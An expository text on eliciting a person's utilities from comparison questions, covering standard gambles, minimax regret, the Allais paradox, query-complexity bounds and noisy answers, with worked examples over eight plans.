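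Continuity guarantees that the probability the learner is looking for exists, and independence lets the learner use it in other gambles. Some people reject continuity because they think no chance of winning $10 could justify a risk of death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 note. If someone did refuse every lottery with any chance of h, she would choose c over all of them, and the learner would wrongly conclude that c is almost as good as a.

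To measure U(c), the learner can use bisection, which means asking about the midpoint of the range that remains:

| Chance of a in the lottery | The person prefers | U(c) must lie between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | c | 0.5 and 1 |
| 0.75 | the lottery | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 0.625 | c | 0.625 and 0.75 |

Each answer halves the range, so after n answers its width is 1/2ⁿ. After seven answers the width is 1/128, or about 0.008, and the learner knows that U(c) is between 0.695 and 0.703. Any number in that range is within 0.01 of U(c).

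The learner first has to know which plans are best and worst. It can compare the eight plans in four pairs, then find the best of the four winners with three more comparisons and the worst of the four losers with another three. This takes 10 comparisons. Seven standard gambles for each of the other six plans bring the total to 10 + 6 × 7 = 52. Finding the best plan alone takes only seven comparisons, so the person has to answer 45 more questions for the learner to measure the gaps.

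A standard gamble produces a number with a definite meaning, but people disagree about what else that number measures. A person who dislikes risk will prefer c to most lotteries, so c gets a high number even if she says she would be much less happy with c than with a. According to *Expected utility* (2002), Leonard Savage warned against confusing this kind of utility with an older notion of utility in situations without risk, and Kenneth Arrow called measurable utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". The decision theorist Peter Wakker considered it disputable whether numbers measured with gambles apply to decisions made under certainty. The dispute matters more when someone reads the gap between two sure outcomes as a difference in welfare than when a machine chooses between uncertain plans, because the machine needs numbers that predict which gambles the person would want it to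 take.

### Regret needs a scale

The theorem leaves the zero and the unit of utility open. If U fits the person's choices, then so does 100U + 7, and under that function choosing b instead of a has a regret of 5 rather than 0.05. A promise to keep regret below 0.1 therefore means nothing until someone fixes the unit. Using normalised regret amounts to setting

U(best) − U(worst) = 1

With this convention, plan b is worth 0.95 if the person finds it exactly as good as a lottery with a 95% chance of a and a 5% chance of h. A regret of 0.05 is therefore as bad for her as a 5% risk of getting the worst plan instead of the best.

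The convention makes regret depend on which outcomes are on the list. If someone adds a ninth plan so terrible that the difference between best and worst becomes ten times as large, the regret of choosing d instead of a falls from 0.50 to 0.05, although the person minds the mistake just as much as before. A guarantee that regret is at most 0.05 would exclude d on the original list but allow it on the longer one. The designer should therefore ask for a much smaller regret when the list contains a catastrophe than when it contains only eight tolerable plans.

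The unit also affects any learner that averages over possible people. Boutilier (2003) found that decisions based on such averages are sensitive to how one writes down each utility function. In the earlier example, Dewey's value learner gave its two candidate functions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and it preferred a plan worth 0.9 under both to a plan worth 1 under the likelier candidate and 0 under the other. Multiplying the likelier candidate's numbers by ten doesn't change what a person with that function would choose, even between gambles. But it raises the averages to 7.38 for the first plan and 8 for the second, so the learner switches to the second. If the same outcomes are best and worst under every candidate, the learner can avoid this by setting their utilities to 1 and 0. Otherwise, choosing the units partly determines how much each candidate counts, much as it does when one adds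 up several people's utilities.

### Asking only what the decision requires

Measuring everything to within 0.01 is often a waste. In the choice between c and an even chance of a or h, the first standard gamble showed that c is better, so the other six questions about c were unnecessary. A learner needs a way to decide which questions matter and when to stop.

One solution is to calculate how much the person could still lose. Let 𝒰ₜ be the set of utility functions that fit her first t answers, as before. The maximum regret of an option x is

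MR(x) = max over u in 𝒰ₜ of [max over y of u(y) − u(x)]

where x and y can be lotteries, with u(x) standing for expected utility. The learner picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. That smallest value is the minimax regret:

MMR = min over x of MR(x)

Whatever the person's true utilities are, she loses at most MMR. An extra answer can only remove functions from 𝒰ₜ, so it can't raise this bound. The learner stops asking when the bound falls to a level its designers accept.

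Suppose the choice is between c and a lottery with a 72% chance of a and a 28% chance of h. After the three questions in the table, U(c) lies between 0.625 and 0.75. The machine could lose up to 0.72 − 0.625 = 0.095 by taking c, but only up to 0.75 − 0.72 = 0.03 by taking the lottery. So it takes the lottery, and if its designers accept a regret of 0.05, it asks no more questions. Its actual regret is zero, because U(c) is 0.70, below the lottery's 0.72. With only two options, the machine could just ask the person which she prefers. The method is more useful when there are dozens of options and each is a lottery over many outcomes.

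This stopping rule requires information about gaps in utility. If the learner compares only sure outcomes and its class contains every utility function, the maximum regret of an option x stays close to 1 until the learner has proved that x is the best. This is because, as long as some option y might be better than x, a utility function that gives y nearly 1 and x nearly 0 still fits the answers.

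*Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* (Wang and Boutilier, 2003) used minimax regret to choose questions as well as decisions. Its learner knows the best and worst outcomes and the probability of each outcome under each decision. It asks only standard gambles, so each answer raises the lower bound or reduces the upper bound on one outcome's utility. To find how far one decision could fall short of a second, the learner assigns the highest possible utility to each outcome that the second decision makes more likely and the lowest possible utility to every other outcome.

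Wang and Boutilier compared three rules for picking the next question. The most cautious, maximin improvement, picks the question that most reduces the minimax regret if the less helpful answer comes. This rule often gets stuck, because every available question may have an answer that brings no immediate improvement. Maximum average improvement gives the two answers equal weight. It can also get stuck, by repeatedly picking a question whose answer is already known. Maximum expected improvement avoids both problems by weighting each answer by its probability. Wang and Boutilier proved that this rule finds a question with a positive expected improvement as long as some regret remains.

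In their first experiment, simulated users bid for three goods in separate auctions at a low, medium or high price, giving 27 decisions and eight possible outcomes. Over 40 runs, maximum expected improvement reduced the average guaranteed regret to below 0.1 within 20 questions and to about 0.04 within 40. The true regret of its recommendations was already below 0.1 after five questions and near zero within 20. Maximum average improvement still had a guaranteed regret of 0.18 after 40 questions, which was worse than choosing questions at random. Maximin improvement stopped making progress after at most five questions in every run, with an average guaranteed regret of 0.8. Measuring eight outcomes to within 0.01 would take at least 42 standard gambles, even if the learner already knew which were best and worst.

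The winning rule needs probabilities for the answers only to choose questions. If they are wrong, the person may have to answer more questions, but the regret bound remains valid. Wang and Boutilier tested this on a choice between flights from Toronto to San Francisco, where the users' true utilities were clustered. With a rough approximation of the right distribution, the learner had zero true regret within four questions in every run. Its regret still fell very quickly when it used an incorrect, uniform distribution.

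Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, extended the approach to agents that act in steps. The person's reward for each action in each state is uncertain, and the learner asks whether a given reward is at least b, which can be rephrased as a standard gamble. They compared minimax regret with the maximin rule, which picks the policy whose lowest possible value is highest. The maximin rule can be far too cautious. If all that is known about U(c) is that it is above 0.4, the rule picks an even chance of a or h over c, because the gamble is worth 0.5 and c might be worth little more than 0.4. The person could then lose nearly 0.5 in utility. Minimax regret picks c, which could lose her at most 0.1.

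Regan and Boutilier's simplest way of choosing questions is to ask about the reward with the widest remaining range. A better way multiplies the width of each range by how often the current policy collects that reward, does the same for the rival policy that might beat it by the most, and asks about the reward with the largest product. A reward that neither policy ever collects can't affect the current bound, so the learner doesn't ask about it. They adapted both approaches from *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, which applies minimax regret to choosing product configurations.

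On 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the better approach found a provably optimal policy in fewer than 100 questions on average. It found a near-optimal policy in fewer than 50, but could not yet prove that the policy was this good. At the end, the total width of the ranges was still 67.8% of its starting value. When the learner asked about the widest range instead, it found out more about the person's rewards, reducing the total width to 15.6%, but its regret fell more slowly. In a larger problem about sharing computing resources between two servers, with 900 unknown rewards, regret was almost zero after 200 questions, and the learner had asked about only 12% of the rewards.

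These results come from simulated users who never make a mistake, so they measure how well the algorithms choose questions, not how well people can answer them. The method also requires so much computation that calculating the exact minimax regret was feasible only for small problems, and Regan and Boutilier used an approximation for the server problem. They also left open the problem that a person may call a state good because it leads to other good states, when the learner needs a judgment of the immediate reward alone.

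### Comparing several decisions at once

A lottery uses a probability to measure how much better one outcome is than another. *Agnostic learning with unknown utilities* instead uses repetition, through k-comparisons in which a person compares decisions across k situations at once.

In the earlier example, no available rule got both Monday and Tuesday right, and single comparisons couldn't show which mistake was worse. Suppose the two days are equally common, and a mistake loses 1 unit of utility on one of them and almost none on the other. A learner that picks the wrong rule then loses about 0.5 per day on average, and observing more days doesn't reduce this loss. The paper proves that single comparisons can leave a constant loss like this whenever no available rule is right everywhere. If some rule gets every sampled situation right, single comparisons can identify it, and not knowing the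 utilities adds no loss.

The paper's algorithm, Comptron, first finds the situation in which a mistake loses the most value. It then works out the loss from every other mistake as a fraction of that one. Say a mistake on a Monday loses 1.00 and one on a Tuesday loses 0.70, and that the person can compare up to eight situations at once. The person first compares getting four Tuesdays right with getting two Mondays right. The Tuesdays are worth more, by 2.80 to 2.00, so a Tuesday mistake loses at least half as much as a Monday mistake. The person then compares four Tuesdays with three Mondays. The Mondays are worth more, by 3.00 to 2.80, so the fraction is between 0.5 and 0.75. These are the same first two steps as in the bisection for plan c.

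With k situations per question, Comptron estimates each cost to within 2/k times the largest cost. For n sampled situations it needs on the order of n log k questions, and the loss from not knowing the utilities shrinks in proportion to 1/k. No algorithm can do better on every problem, because a k-comparison can't distinguish costs that are too close together. For instance, if a Monday mistake costs 1 and k is 10, the answers are the same whether a Tuesday mistake costs 0.95 or 0.99. The paper also describes a learner that does better on easier problems, but it needs on the order of nᵏ questions.

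Comparisons between lotteries are a special case of k-comparisons with no limit on k. Standard gambles are shorter but require the person to understand what a 70% chance is, while k-comparisons require her to keep many situations in mind. The paper notes that answers may become noisier and more biased as k grows, and leaves this for later work. If so, the best k in practice will be smaller than the theorems imply.

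### Do people judge gambles well enough?

The most common objection to standard gambles is that people's choices between lotteries don't follow expected utility. As *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* recounts, economists at first took the theory to describe how people choose as well as how they should choose. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais proposed pairs of gambles for which it fails as a description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a version with 100 numbered tickets, one of which someone draws at random:

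| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L₂ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L₃ | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L₄ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L₂ to L₁ and also prefer L₃ to L₄. No utility function allows both, because the first preference requires 0.34 · u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 · u($2,500) + 0.01 · u($0), and the second requires it to be smaller. The two pairs differ only in the last column, where both lotteries in a pair pay the same, so the preferences violate independence. A common explanation is that people give extra weight to a guaranteed result, such as the $2,400 in L₂.

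This is awkward for standard gambles, because each one compares a certain outcome with an uncertain one. Suppose the person's choices between uncertain options fit the table of eight utilities, but she favours anything certain, so she picks c over the lottery until the chance of a reaches 0.80. Bisection then sets U(c) at 0.80. The learner cannot detect the error, because bisection never includes two questions whose answers could conflict. Later it must choose between a 50% chance of c and a 38% chance of a, with h otherwise in both cases. It calculates expected utilities of 0.40 and 0.38 and picks the first. The person would prefer the second, because the first is worth only 0.35 to her.

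The learner can remove the certain option by asking the person to compare a 50% chance of c with a chance q of a, with h otherwise in both cases. If independence holds between uncertain options, the person switches when q is half of U(c). Here she switches at 0.35, which gives the correct value of 0.70. But for the learner to reach the same precision, she has to notice differences in probability half as large as before.

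Wakker and Deneffe, in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, proposed a more general solution, the trade-off method. It uses an event E and two fixed prizes, R and a smaller one, r. The learner starts from an amount of money x₀ and looks for an x₁ that makes the person indifferent between "x₁ if E happens, r if not" and "x₀ if E happens, R if not". The move from x₀ to x₁ exactly compensates her for getting r instead of R. Next the learner looks for an x₂ that compensates her for the same loss when she starts from x₁. Since the loss and the event are the same both times, the gap in utility between x₀ and x₁ must equal the gap between x₁ and x₂. This holds even if she badly misjudges how likely E is, as long as she misjudges it the same way in both questions.

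Wakker and Deneffe acknowledge that the method usually requires a few more questions. It also works best with outcomes one can adjust finely, like money. With eight fixed plans, the learner can't adjust a plan to the point where the person is indifferent, so it can determine only whether particular gaps are larger or smaller than a common yardstick.

A person may also find two options too close in value to choose between. Regan and Boutilier let her answer "I'm not sure", and the learner then treats the reward as close to the value it asked about.

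All of these methods treat the preference for certainty as a distortion to work around. *Zut Allais*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends that view by arguing that raising a probability from 0.33 to 0.34 must count for as much as raising it from 0.99 to 1, because otherwise new information will reverse a person's preferences and let someone drain her of money. Suppose she holds L₄ and pays a cent to exchange it for L₃. The organiser then announces that the winning ticket is among the first 34. She now has a 33 in 34 chance of $2,500, and if she would rather have $2,400 for certain, she pays another cent to switch back to L₄, leaving her with the lottery she started with and two cents less.

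But some people stand by their choices after thinking about them. Mongin (2019) discusses an approach that collects people's reflective judgements as well as their choices, and uses the judgements to identify which people are rational. He argues that if some of the rational people endorse a decision rule, their endorsement gives the rule a normative warrant. On this view, a considered preference for certainty could be one of the values the machine should learn, and better questions about gambles would not capture it. Suppose the person who picks c over any lottery with less than an 80% chance of a still wants c on reflection. A learner that has correctly measured U(c) as 0.70 would nevertheless give her the lottery with a 72% chance of a and calculate a regret of zero.

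## How many comparisons are needed when every answer is correct?

A learner doesn't need lotteries to find the best outcome or to rank the outcomes. If H never makes a mistake, the number of questions this takes depends mostly on what the learner may assume about U.

### Finding the best outcome and sorting them all

Suppose no two of the n outcomes are equally good, and the learner assumes nothing else about U. It can find the best outcome with n − 1 comparisons (7 for the eight plans) by comparing the winner so far with each remaining outcome in turn. No learner can guarantee finding it with fewer. Each comparison has one loser, so after n − 2 comparisons at least two outcomes have never lost. Any of these could have the highest utility without changing H's answers, so the learner can't be sure which outcome is best.

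Tolerating a few failures hardly reduces the number of comparisons needed. A learner that may fail 1% of the time can leave out a random 1% of the outcomes and find the best of the rest, but it can't avoid more than about 1% of the comparisons.

Sorting all the outcomes takes more comparisons. If a learner always stops after at most t comparisons, H can give it at most 2ᵗ different sequences of answers, so it has at most 2ᵗ different outputs. The eight plans have 40,320 possible orders. Fifteen comparisons can distinguish at most 2¹⁵ = 32,768 of them, so the learner needs at least 16. A simple method is to insert the plans one by one into a sorted list, finding each plan's place by repeatedly comparing it with the middle of the remaining range. This takes up to 1 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 17 comparisons. Merge insertion, a more intricate method, needs at most 16, so the lower bound is exact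 for eight plans.

In any problem, a learner needs at least log₂ M comparisons to tell M possibilities apart, because each answer gives at most one bit of information. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) applies this bound to sorting. There are n! ways to order n items, so sorting them takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons, which grows like n log₂ n.

The counting bound can be much too low. Any of the eight plans may be the best, so the bound for finding the best one is log₂ 8 = 3 comparisons, but the true number is 7. Three would be enough only if every answer ruled out half the remaining candidates. Without assumptions about U, a comparison rules out at most one candidate, the loser.

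For most real choices, n − 1 comparisons are too many to ask. If 100 yes-or-no features describe each outcome, there are 2¹⁰⁰ outcomes, or about 10³⁰. A person who answered one question a second would take about 4 × 10²² years to find the best one. The learner therefore has to accept a less than optimal outcome or assume something about U.

### Settling for the top 1%

Suppose the learner draws 299 outcomes at random and finds the best of them with 298 comparisons. Each draw misses the top 1% of all outcomes with probability 0.99, so all 299 miss it with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 0.0495. With a probability of just over 95%, then, at least one draw lies in the top 1%. The winner is at least as good as every other draw, so it lies there too. (With 298 draws the chance of missing is 0.05004, which is slightly too high.)

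The calculation doesn't depend on the number of outcomes, so the same 298 comparisons are enough for a thousand outcomes or for 10³⁰. To reach the top 0.1% with the same confidence, the learner needs 2,995 draws. In general, it needs about (1/q) · ln(1/δ) draws to reach the top fraction q with probability 1 − δ.

"Top 1%" is relative to the source the learner draws from. Most combinations of 100 features are probably useless, so beating 99% of them may not be much of an achievement. Beating 99% of the plans that competent people might propose is a much better result.

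The guarantee concerns rank, so it doesn't limit regret if the outcomes in the top 1% differ greatly in utility. Suppose an outcome is worth 1 if ten particular features are all right and at most 0.1 otherwise. Only one combination in 1,024 has all ten right, and 299 random draws will often miss every such outcome. The learner still ends up in the top 1% in 95% of runs, but its regret is at least 0.9 in about 75% of runs. If Soares is right that failure on one dimension of value can destroy nearly all of it, real utilities may often look like this, and the learner can't tell from H's answers whether they do.

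### When utility is a weighted sum

Suppose instead that the learner knows U to be linear, so that

U(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ

where x₁ to xₘ are the outcome's features and w₁ to wₘ are unknown weights. With 100 yes-or-no features, and every combination available, this assumption reduces the number of comparisons from about 10³⁰ to 100. The learner compares the outcome that has only the first feature with the outcome that has none, does the same for each of the other features, and keeps those that are improvements. No learner can guarantee to do better. Any of the 2¹⁰⁰ combinations might be the best, so the counting bound is also 100.

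This trick needs only the sign of each weight. When features vary by degree and the machine has to trade one off against another, the relative sizes of the weights also matter. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* analyses this case, with features between 0 and 1 and nonnegative weights that sum to 1.

A passive learner can predict the person's answers without being able to recover her weights. Each answer depends only on the difference between the two outcomes' features, and her weights divide all possible differences into those she likes and those she doesn't. The learner therefore only needs to approximate this boundary, which is a standard problem in machine learning. To predict all but a fraction ε of new answers, with probability 1 − δ, it needs on the order of (m + log(1/δ))/ε random pairs. For 100 features, 1% error and 95% confidence, this is about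 10,000 pairs, ignoring constants.

A learner may be unable to recover the weights, however many random pairs it sees. In the speed and safety example, suppose one plan in every pair is both faster and safer. The person always picks that plan, whether she cares only about speed or only about safety. The learner can therefore predict all her answers without learning anything about the weights.

Errors in the answers make prediction harder too. In the common models of human error, the chance of a wrong answer approaches one half as the two outcomes become closer in value. If the outcomes in each pair are extremely close, each answer is almost a coin toss, and the paper proves that the number of answers needed can then grow exponentially in 1/ε. This result is less serious than it may sound, because a machine that picks the wrong plan from such a pair does the person almost no harm. The difficulty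 also disappears if the pairs are spread out enough for near-ties to be rare.

### Choosing the trade-offs to ask about

An adaptive learner can construct the pairs it needs. Suppose a person's weight on speed is 0.3 and her weight on safety is 0.7. The learner describes two plans, one faster by 1 − t and the other safer by t. She prefers the faster plan when 0.3 · (1 − t) > 0.7 · t, which simplifies to t < 0.3. She picks the safer plan at t = 0.5, the faster one at t = 0.25, and the safer one at t = 0.375. These answers place her weight on speed between 0.25 and 0.375, and each further answer halves the range.

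This is the same bisection as in the standard gamble, but without a lottery. Sure outcomes are enough because the learner assumes from the start that U is linear, which rules out the square of U. If U isn't linear, the measured weights may be meaningless.

For m features, the paper's algorithm runs such a search along m − 1 directions, until it has confined the weights to a box whose centre is within distance ε of them. This takes on the order of m · log(√m/ε) questions. For a fixed number of features, no algorithm can do much better as ε shrinks, because the number of weight vectors it must tell apart grows like (1/ε)^(m−1). When the answers contain errors, the algorithm repeats each question and takes the majority answer, and for the most common model of error the number of questions remains polynomial.

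Accurate weights also limit regret, which accurate predictions don't. Let ŵ be the estimated weights, x̂ the outcome they favour and x* the true best. Since ŵ rates x̂ at least as highly as x*, the regret is at most

(w − ŵ) · (x* − x̂) ≤ ε√m

because the first vector has a length of at most ε and the second a length of at most √m. For a regret of at most 0.05 with 100 features, ε must be 0.005, which takes on the order of 1,100 questions. The bound is the same however many outcomes the machine chooses from.

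The algorithm assumes that the learner can describe an outcome with whatever features the search requires. The paper acknowledges the common objection that people may be unable to interpret such artificial outcomes. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017), in *Active classification with comparison queries*, cite Lang and Baum's 1992 experiments as evidence that algorithms with too wide a choice of questions can do badly in practice. They therefore restrict their learner to outcomes that already exist.

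### Ranking outcomes around an ideal

With a linear utility, more of a good feature is always better. But people often want an intermediate amount, as with room temperature or lens strength. Jamieson and Nowak model this by placing the outcomes at known points in m-dimensional space. The person's ideal is an unknown point in the same space, and of two outcomes, she prefers the one nearer to it.

If outcomes are points in space and the person prefers whichever is closer to their ideal point, the learner finds out from each answer which side of a boundary the ideal lies on. The boundary consists of the points equally far from the two outcomes. In a plane, 100 outcomes have 4,950 such boundaries, which divide it into about 12 million regions, one for each possible ranking. Without the spatial assumption there would be 100! rankings, about 10¹⁵⁸. The assumption therefore lowers the counting bound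 for identifying the ranking from 525 comparisons to 24. For n outcomes in m dimensions, the number of rankings grows like n^(2m), so the bound grows like 2m log₂ n.

Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm takes the outcomes in random order and compares each new outcome with the earlier ones. It queries the human only if the ideal could still lie on either side of the boundary between the two outcomes. Otherwise, earlier answers already determine the result. Once the algorithm has placed k outcomes, the region that contains the ideal is usually so small that the chance of needing a query for any particular comparison is on the order of m/k². The next outcome has k such comparisons, so it needs on the order of m/k queries on average. Adding these up over all n outcomes gives a total on the order of m log n.

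In simulations with 100 outcomes and between 1 and 100 dimensions, the algorithm needed at most twice as many questions as the counting bound. By contrast, in two dimensions, a passive learner that receives 70% of all 4,950 pairs at random can identify the ranking with a probability of at most about one half. It could have worked out the answers to most random pairs, and it may have to wait a long time for the few that would tell it something new.

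The figure of m log n is an average over all possible rankings. In two or more dimensions, some arrangements include a region with n − 1 boundaries. If the ideal lies in that region, the learner may have to check every boundary, and the spatial assumption saves much less. Jamieson and Nowak consider such arrangements atypical. They give the example of an optician who finds a good prescription among millions with a handful of "better or worse?" questions, because the optician knows how the lenses relate to each other.

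### Working out answers instead of asking

A learner needs fewer questions whenever one answer implies others. Suppose a house has 100 optional features and a person's utility is linear in them. If she prefers a house with only a garden to one with only a garage, she must also prefer a garden and balcony to a garage and balcony, because the balcony adds the same utility to both. Her answer settles the comparison for every combination of the other 98 features, or about 3 × 10²⁹ pairs of houses.

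Kane and colleagues turned this into a general measure of difficulty. Their learner must learn which outcomes a person likes. It can ask about a single outcome ("do you like this film?") or ask her to compare two. H accepts only comparisons, but a question about a single outcome is equivalent to comparing that outcome with a fixed reference that the person finds just acceptable.

The inference dimension is the smallest number k such that any set of k outcomes contains one for which the learner can work out whether the person likes it from her answers about the others. If the outcomes lie on a line and she likes everything to one side of a threshold, k is 3. If they lie in a plane and a straight line separates the outcomes she likes from the rest, k is 5.

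A low inference dimension allows a simple algorithm. The learner takes a random sample somewhat larger than k, asks everything about it, and infers what it can about the remaining outcomes. On average this settles a constant fraction of them, and the learner repeats with the rest. For n outcomes it needs on the order of k log k · log n questions. Kane and colleagues also prove that some sets of k outcomes require a number of questions proportional to k.

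With three or more features, the inference dimension of linear classes can be infinite. Kane and colleagues construct n points such that the person may dislike any single one of them or none, and her answers about the other points don't reveal which, so the learner has to check nearly all of them. Such constructions need very finely tuned coordinates, so a limit on precision rules them out. If each outcome takes B bits to describe, about B log n questions are enough, up to smaller factors. For all 2ᵐ combinations of m yes-or-no features, that is roughly m² questions. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) shows that samples from a distribution that meets some weak conditions probably have a low inference dimension, so the bad cases are also rare.

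Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues (2025), in *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles*, adapted the idea to finding the best outcome with comparisons alone. They allow any restriction on which combinations of features are available. For instance, if the machine must pick exactly 50 of 100 features, comparing each feature with nothing no longer works, because neither outcome has 50 features.

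The algorithm repeatedly sorts a random sample of the available outcomes, then discards every outcome that the sorted order shows to be no better than the best in the sample. On average, each round removes at least half of the remaining outcomes. The algorithm needs on the order of m² log² m comparisons, whatever the restriction. This bound covers only the comparisons the person makes. The learner may need an exponential amount of computation to work out which outcomes it can discard.

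They show that fewer comparisons are enough when the weights are whole numbers between −B and B. With 100 features and B = 3, an outcome's utility can take at most 601 values. The learner keeps one example of each value it has met, in order, and places a new outcome by binary search among these examples, using up to 10 comparisons. The search ends either with a new value, which can happen at most 601 times, or with a tie. A tie shows that swapping some features for others leaves utility unchanged, and the learner uses this to place other outcomes without asking H. At most 100 ties can add to what it has already inferred. So about 7,000 comparisons are enough to sort all the available outcomes, provided that H also reports ties. The general bound of m² log² m comes to about 440,000 for 100 features, ignoring constants.

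### Learning the structure from other people

The learner can also save questions by finding out in advance which preferences tend to go together. If it has a probability p for each possibility it must tell apart, the average number of questions is at least the entropy of these probabilities:

Σ p · log₂(1/p)

For the four types of person with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.36 bits. The algorithm that checked the most common type first needed 1.5 questions on average, which is close to this limit. The limit is lower when people's types are more predictable.

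Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, tested this approach on AI assistants that must learn how a new user likes questions answered. Their system asks about criteria, such as the level of detail, rather than pairs of outcomes. It first learns from other users' complete profiles how preferences correlate, which lets it infer a new user's preferences on criteria it never asks about.

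With simulated users who cared about only two to four of the criteria, its answers matched their preferences 80.8% of the time. A system trained by reinforcement learning reached 68.5% and needed between 2.5 and more than 15 times as many interactions. Most of the advantage came from the learned correlations. Choosing each question based on earlier answers saved only about one more question per user, a much smaller gain than Jamieson and Nowak found for ranking. One likely reason is that these conversations had at most five questions, which left few to eliminate.

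### Outcomes on a continuous scale

Temperatures, doses and prices vary continuously, so they have infinitely many possible values. The learner can still find the best one if it knows that U has a single peak. Suppose the ideal room temperature is between 16 and 26 degrees, and comfort falls off on both sides of it. The learner compares 19.8 with 22.2. If the person prefers 22.2, the ideal must be above 19.8, so the learner discards everything below that and compares 22.2 with 23.6. This method, called golden-section search, spaces the points so that each new comparison reuses one from the last, and each answer leaves 61.8% of the range. After ten comparisons, the range is less than a tenth of a degree wide.

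Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012) extended this to outcomes with m adjustable settings in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*. They assume that U curves downwards everywhere, at a rate between two fixed limits, so its peak is neither flat nor a spike. The learner picks one setting at random, finds its best value by a search like the one above while holding the others fixed, and repeats. Each search reduces the expected regret by at least a fixed fraction, which is smaller when there are more settings. The learner needs on the order of m · (log(1/ε))² comparisons to bring the regret below ε.

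They also prove a lower bound for a person who makes mistakes, but it becomes trivial as her error rate goes to zero. For exact answers, the counting bound applies instead. Locating a peak to within a distance r in m dimensions requires distinguishing about (1/r)ᵐ positions, which takes about m · log₂(1/r) comparisons. Near a smooth peak, regret grows with the square of the distance, so each halving of the regret requires at least m/2 more comparisons, or 50 for a machine with 100 settings. This lower bound grows with log(1/ε), while the number of comparisons the algorithm uses grows with log²(1/ε), so they differ by a factor of log(1/ε).

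Cohen-Addad and colleagues refer to a large body of work on this problem, including methods that use gradients, which give the direction in which a function rises fastest. Comparisons can reveal this direction because a smooth utility is almost linear over short distances. The learner can compare a small step in one setting with a small step in another and measure the local weights by bisection, as it did for speed and safety. It then moves all the settings at once. Such methods are hard to apply to choices like that of 50 features out of 100, because the learner would have to ask about outcomes between the available ones, such as half a garden.

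The questions also become harder for a real person as the search proceeds, because the two options in each comparison are almost equally good near the peak. To bring the regret down to 0.0001, a person would have to notice differences of about that size. H can do this only because, by assumption, it never errs.

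## How many more are needed when some answers are wrong?

People misread questions, get tired and waver when two options are close, so a human acting as H will give some wrong answers. The number of extra questions needed depends on which answers tend to be wrong and on whether asking again helps.

### How answers go wrong

In the simplest model, each answer is right with a fixed probability ½ + γ, where γ > 0, and errors are independent. If γ is 0.4, the person errs on 10% of questions and is as likely to prefer h to a as to prefer b to a.

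People are more likely to err when two outcomes are close, so most researchers make the probability depend on the gap:

P(she picks x over y) = F(U(x) − U(y))

F rises with the gap and equals ½ when the gap is zero. In the Bradley–Terry model, F is the logistic function σ(s · gap) = 1/(1 + e^(−s · gap)), where a larger s means the person answers more consistently. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this model as the usual basis for learning a reward function. In Thurstone's model, F is the cumulative normal curve. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* treats both as cases of one process, in which the person perceives each utility with some random error and picks the outcome that seems better.

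If s is 10 for the eight plans, the person picks a over b 62% of the time, a over c 95% of the time, and h over a about once in 22,000 answers.

Errors can also be persistent, which means that the person gives the same wrong answer however often the learner repeats the question. This happens if she misremembers a fact about one of the plans, or if the learner has a fixed set of data with one answer for each pair. (All these errors are random. Someone who leans the same way on every question is a different problem.)

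### The cost of a majority vote

If errors are not persistent, the learner can ask the same question n times and go with the majority. The expected share of right answers is ½ + γ, so the majority can be wrong only if the actual share falls at least γ below this. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, puts the probability of such a shortfall at no more than exp(−2nγ²). To keep it below δ, the learner needs

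n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2γ²)

With s = 10 and δ = 0.05, this gives the following numbers:

| Pair | Gap | Chance of a right answer | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.05 | 0.622 | 100 |
| d and e | 0.10 | 0.731 | 29 |
| c and d | 0.20 | 0.881 | 11 |
| a and c | 0.30 | 0.953 | 8 |

The formula overestimates how many repetitions are needed. An exact calculation gives about 45 for a and b, and one for a and c. By either method, halving a small gap roughly quadruples the number of questions, because γ is proportional to the gap when the gap is small. A gap of 0.01 would take about 2,400 questions.

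The comparisons that take the most queries are therefore the ones whose answers matter least. Mistaking b for a adds only 0.05 to the regret. To find the exact order, a learner still has to settle every close pair, without knowing in advance how close each one is. If the goal is only low regret, it can set a minimum gap and ignore smaller differences.

Suppose the eight plans enter a knockout tournament and the learner cares only about gaps of 0.10 or more. With 39 repetitions per match, the best remaining plan has at most a one in 60 chance per round of losing to a plan at least 0.10 worse. Otherwise it goes through or loses to a plan less than 0.10 worse, so after three rounds the regret is below 0.30 with 95% probability. The seven matches take 7 × 39 = 273 questions. With these plans the regret would be at most 0.05 with the same probability, because b is the only plan within 0.10 of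 a, and no worse plan is within 0.10 of b. To find a itself with the same confidence, the learner would need 137 repetitions per match, or 959 questions, and would have to know that a is better than every other plan by at least 0.05.

### Finding the best outcome and sorting with errors

Feige, Raghavan and colleagues worked out how many comparisons these two tasks take when every answer is right with at least some fixed probability above one half (*Computing with Noisy Information*, 1994). They proved that on the order of n log(1/δ) comparisons are enough to find the best of n outcomes with a chance of error of at most δ, and that no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. The obvious method, which repeats each of the usual n − 1 comparisons until its chance of error is at most δ/n, takes on the order of n log(n/δ).

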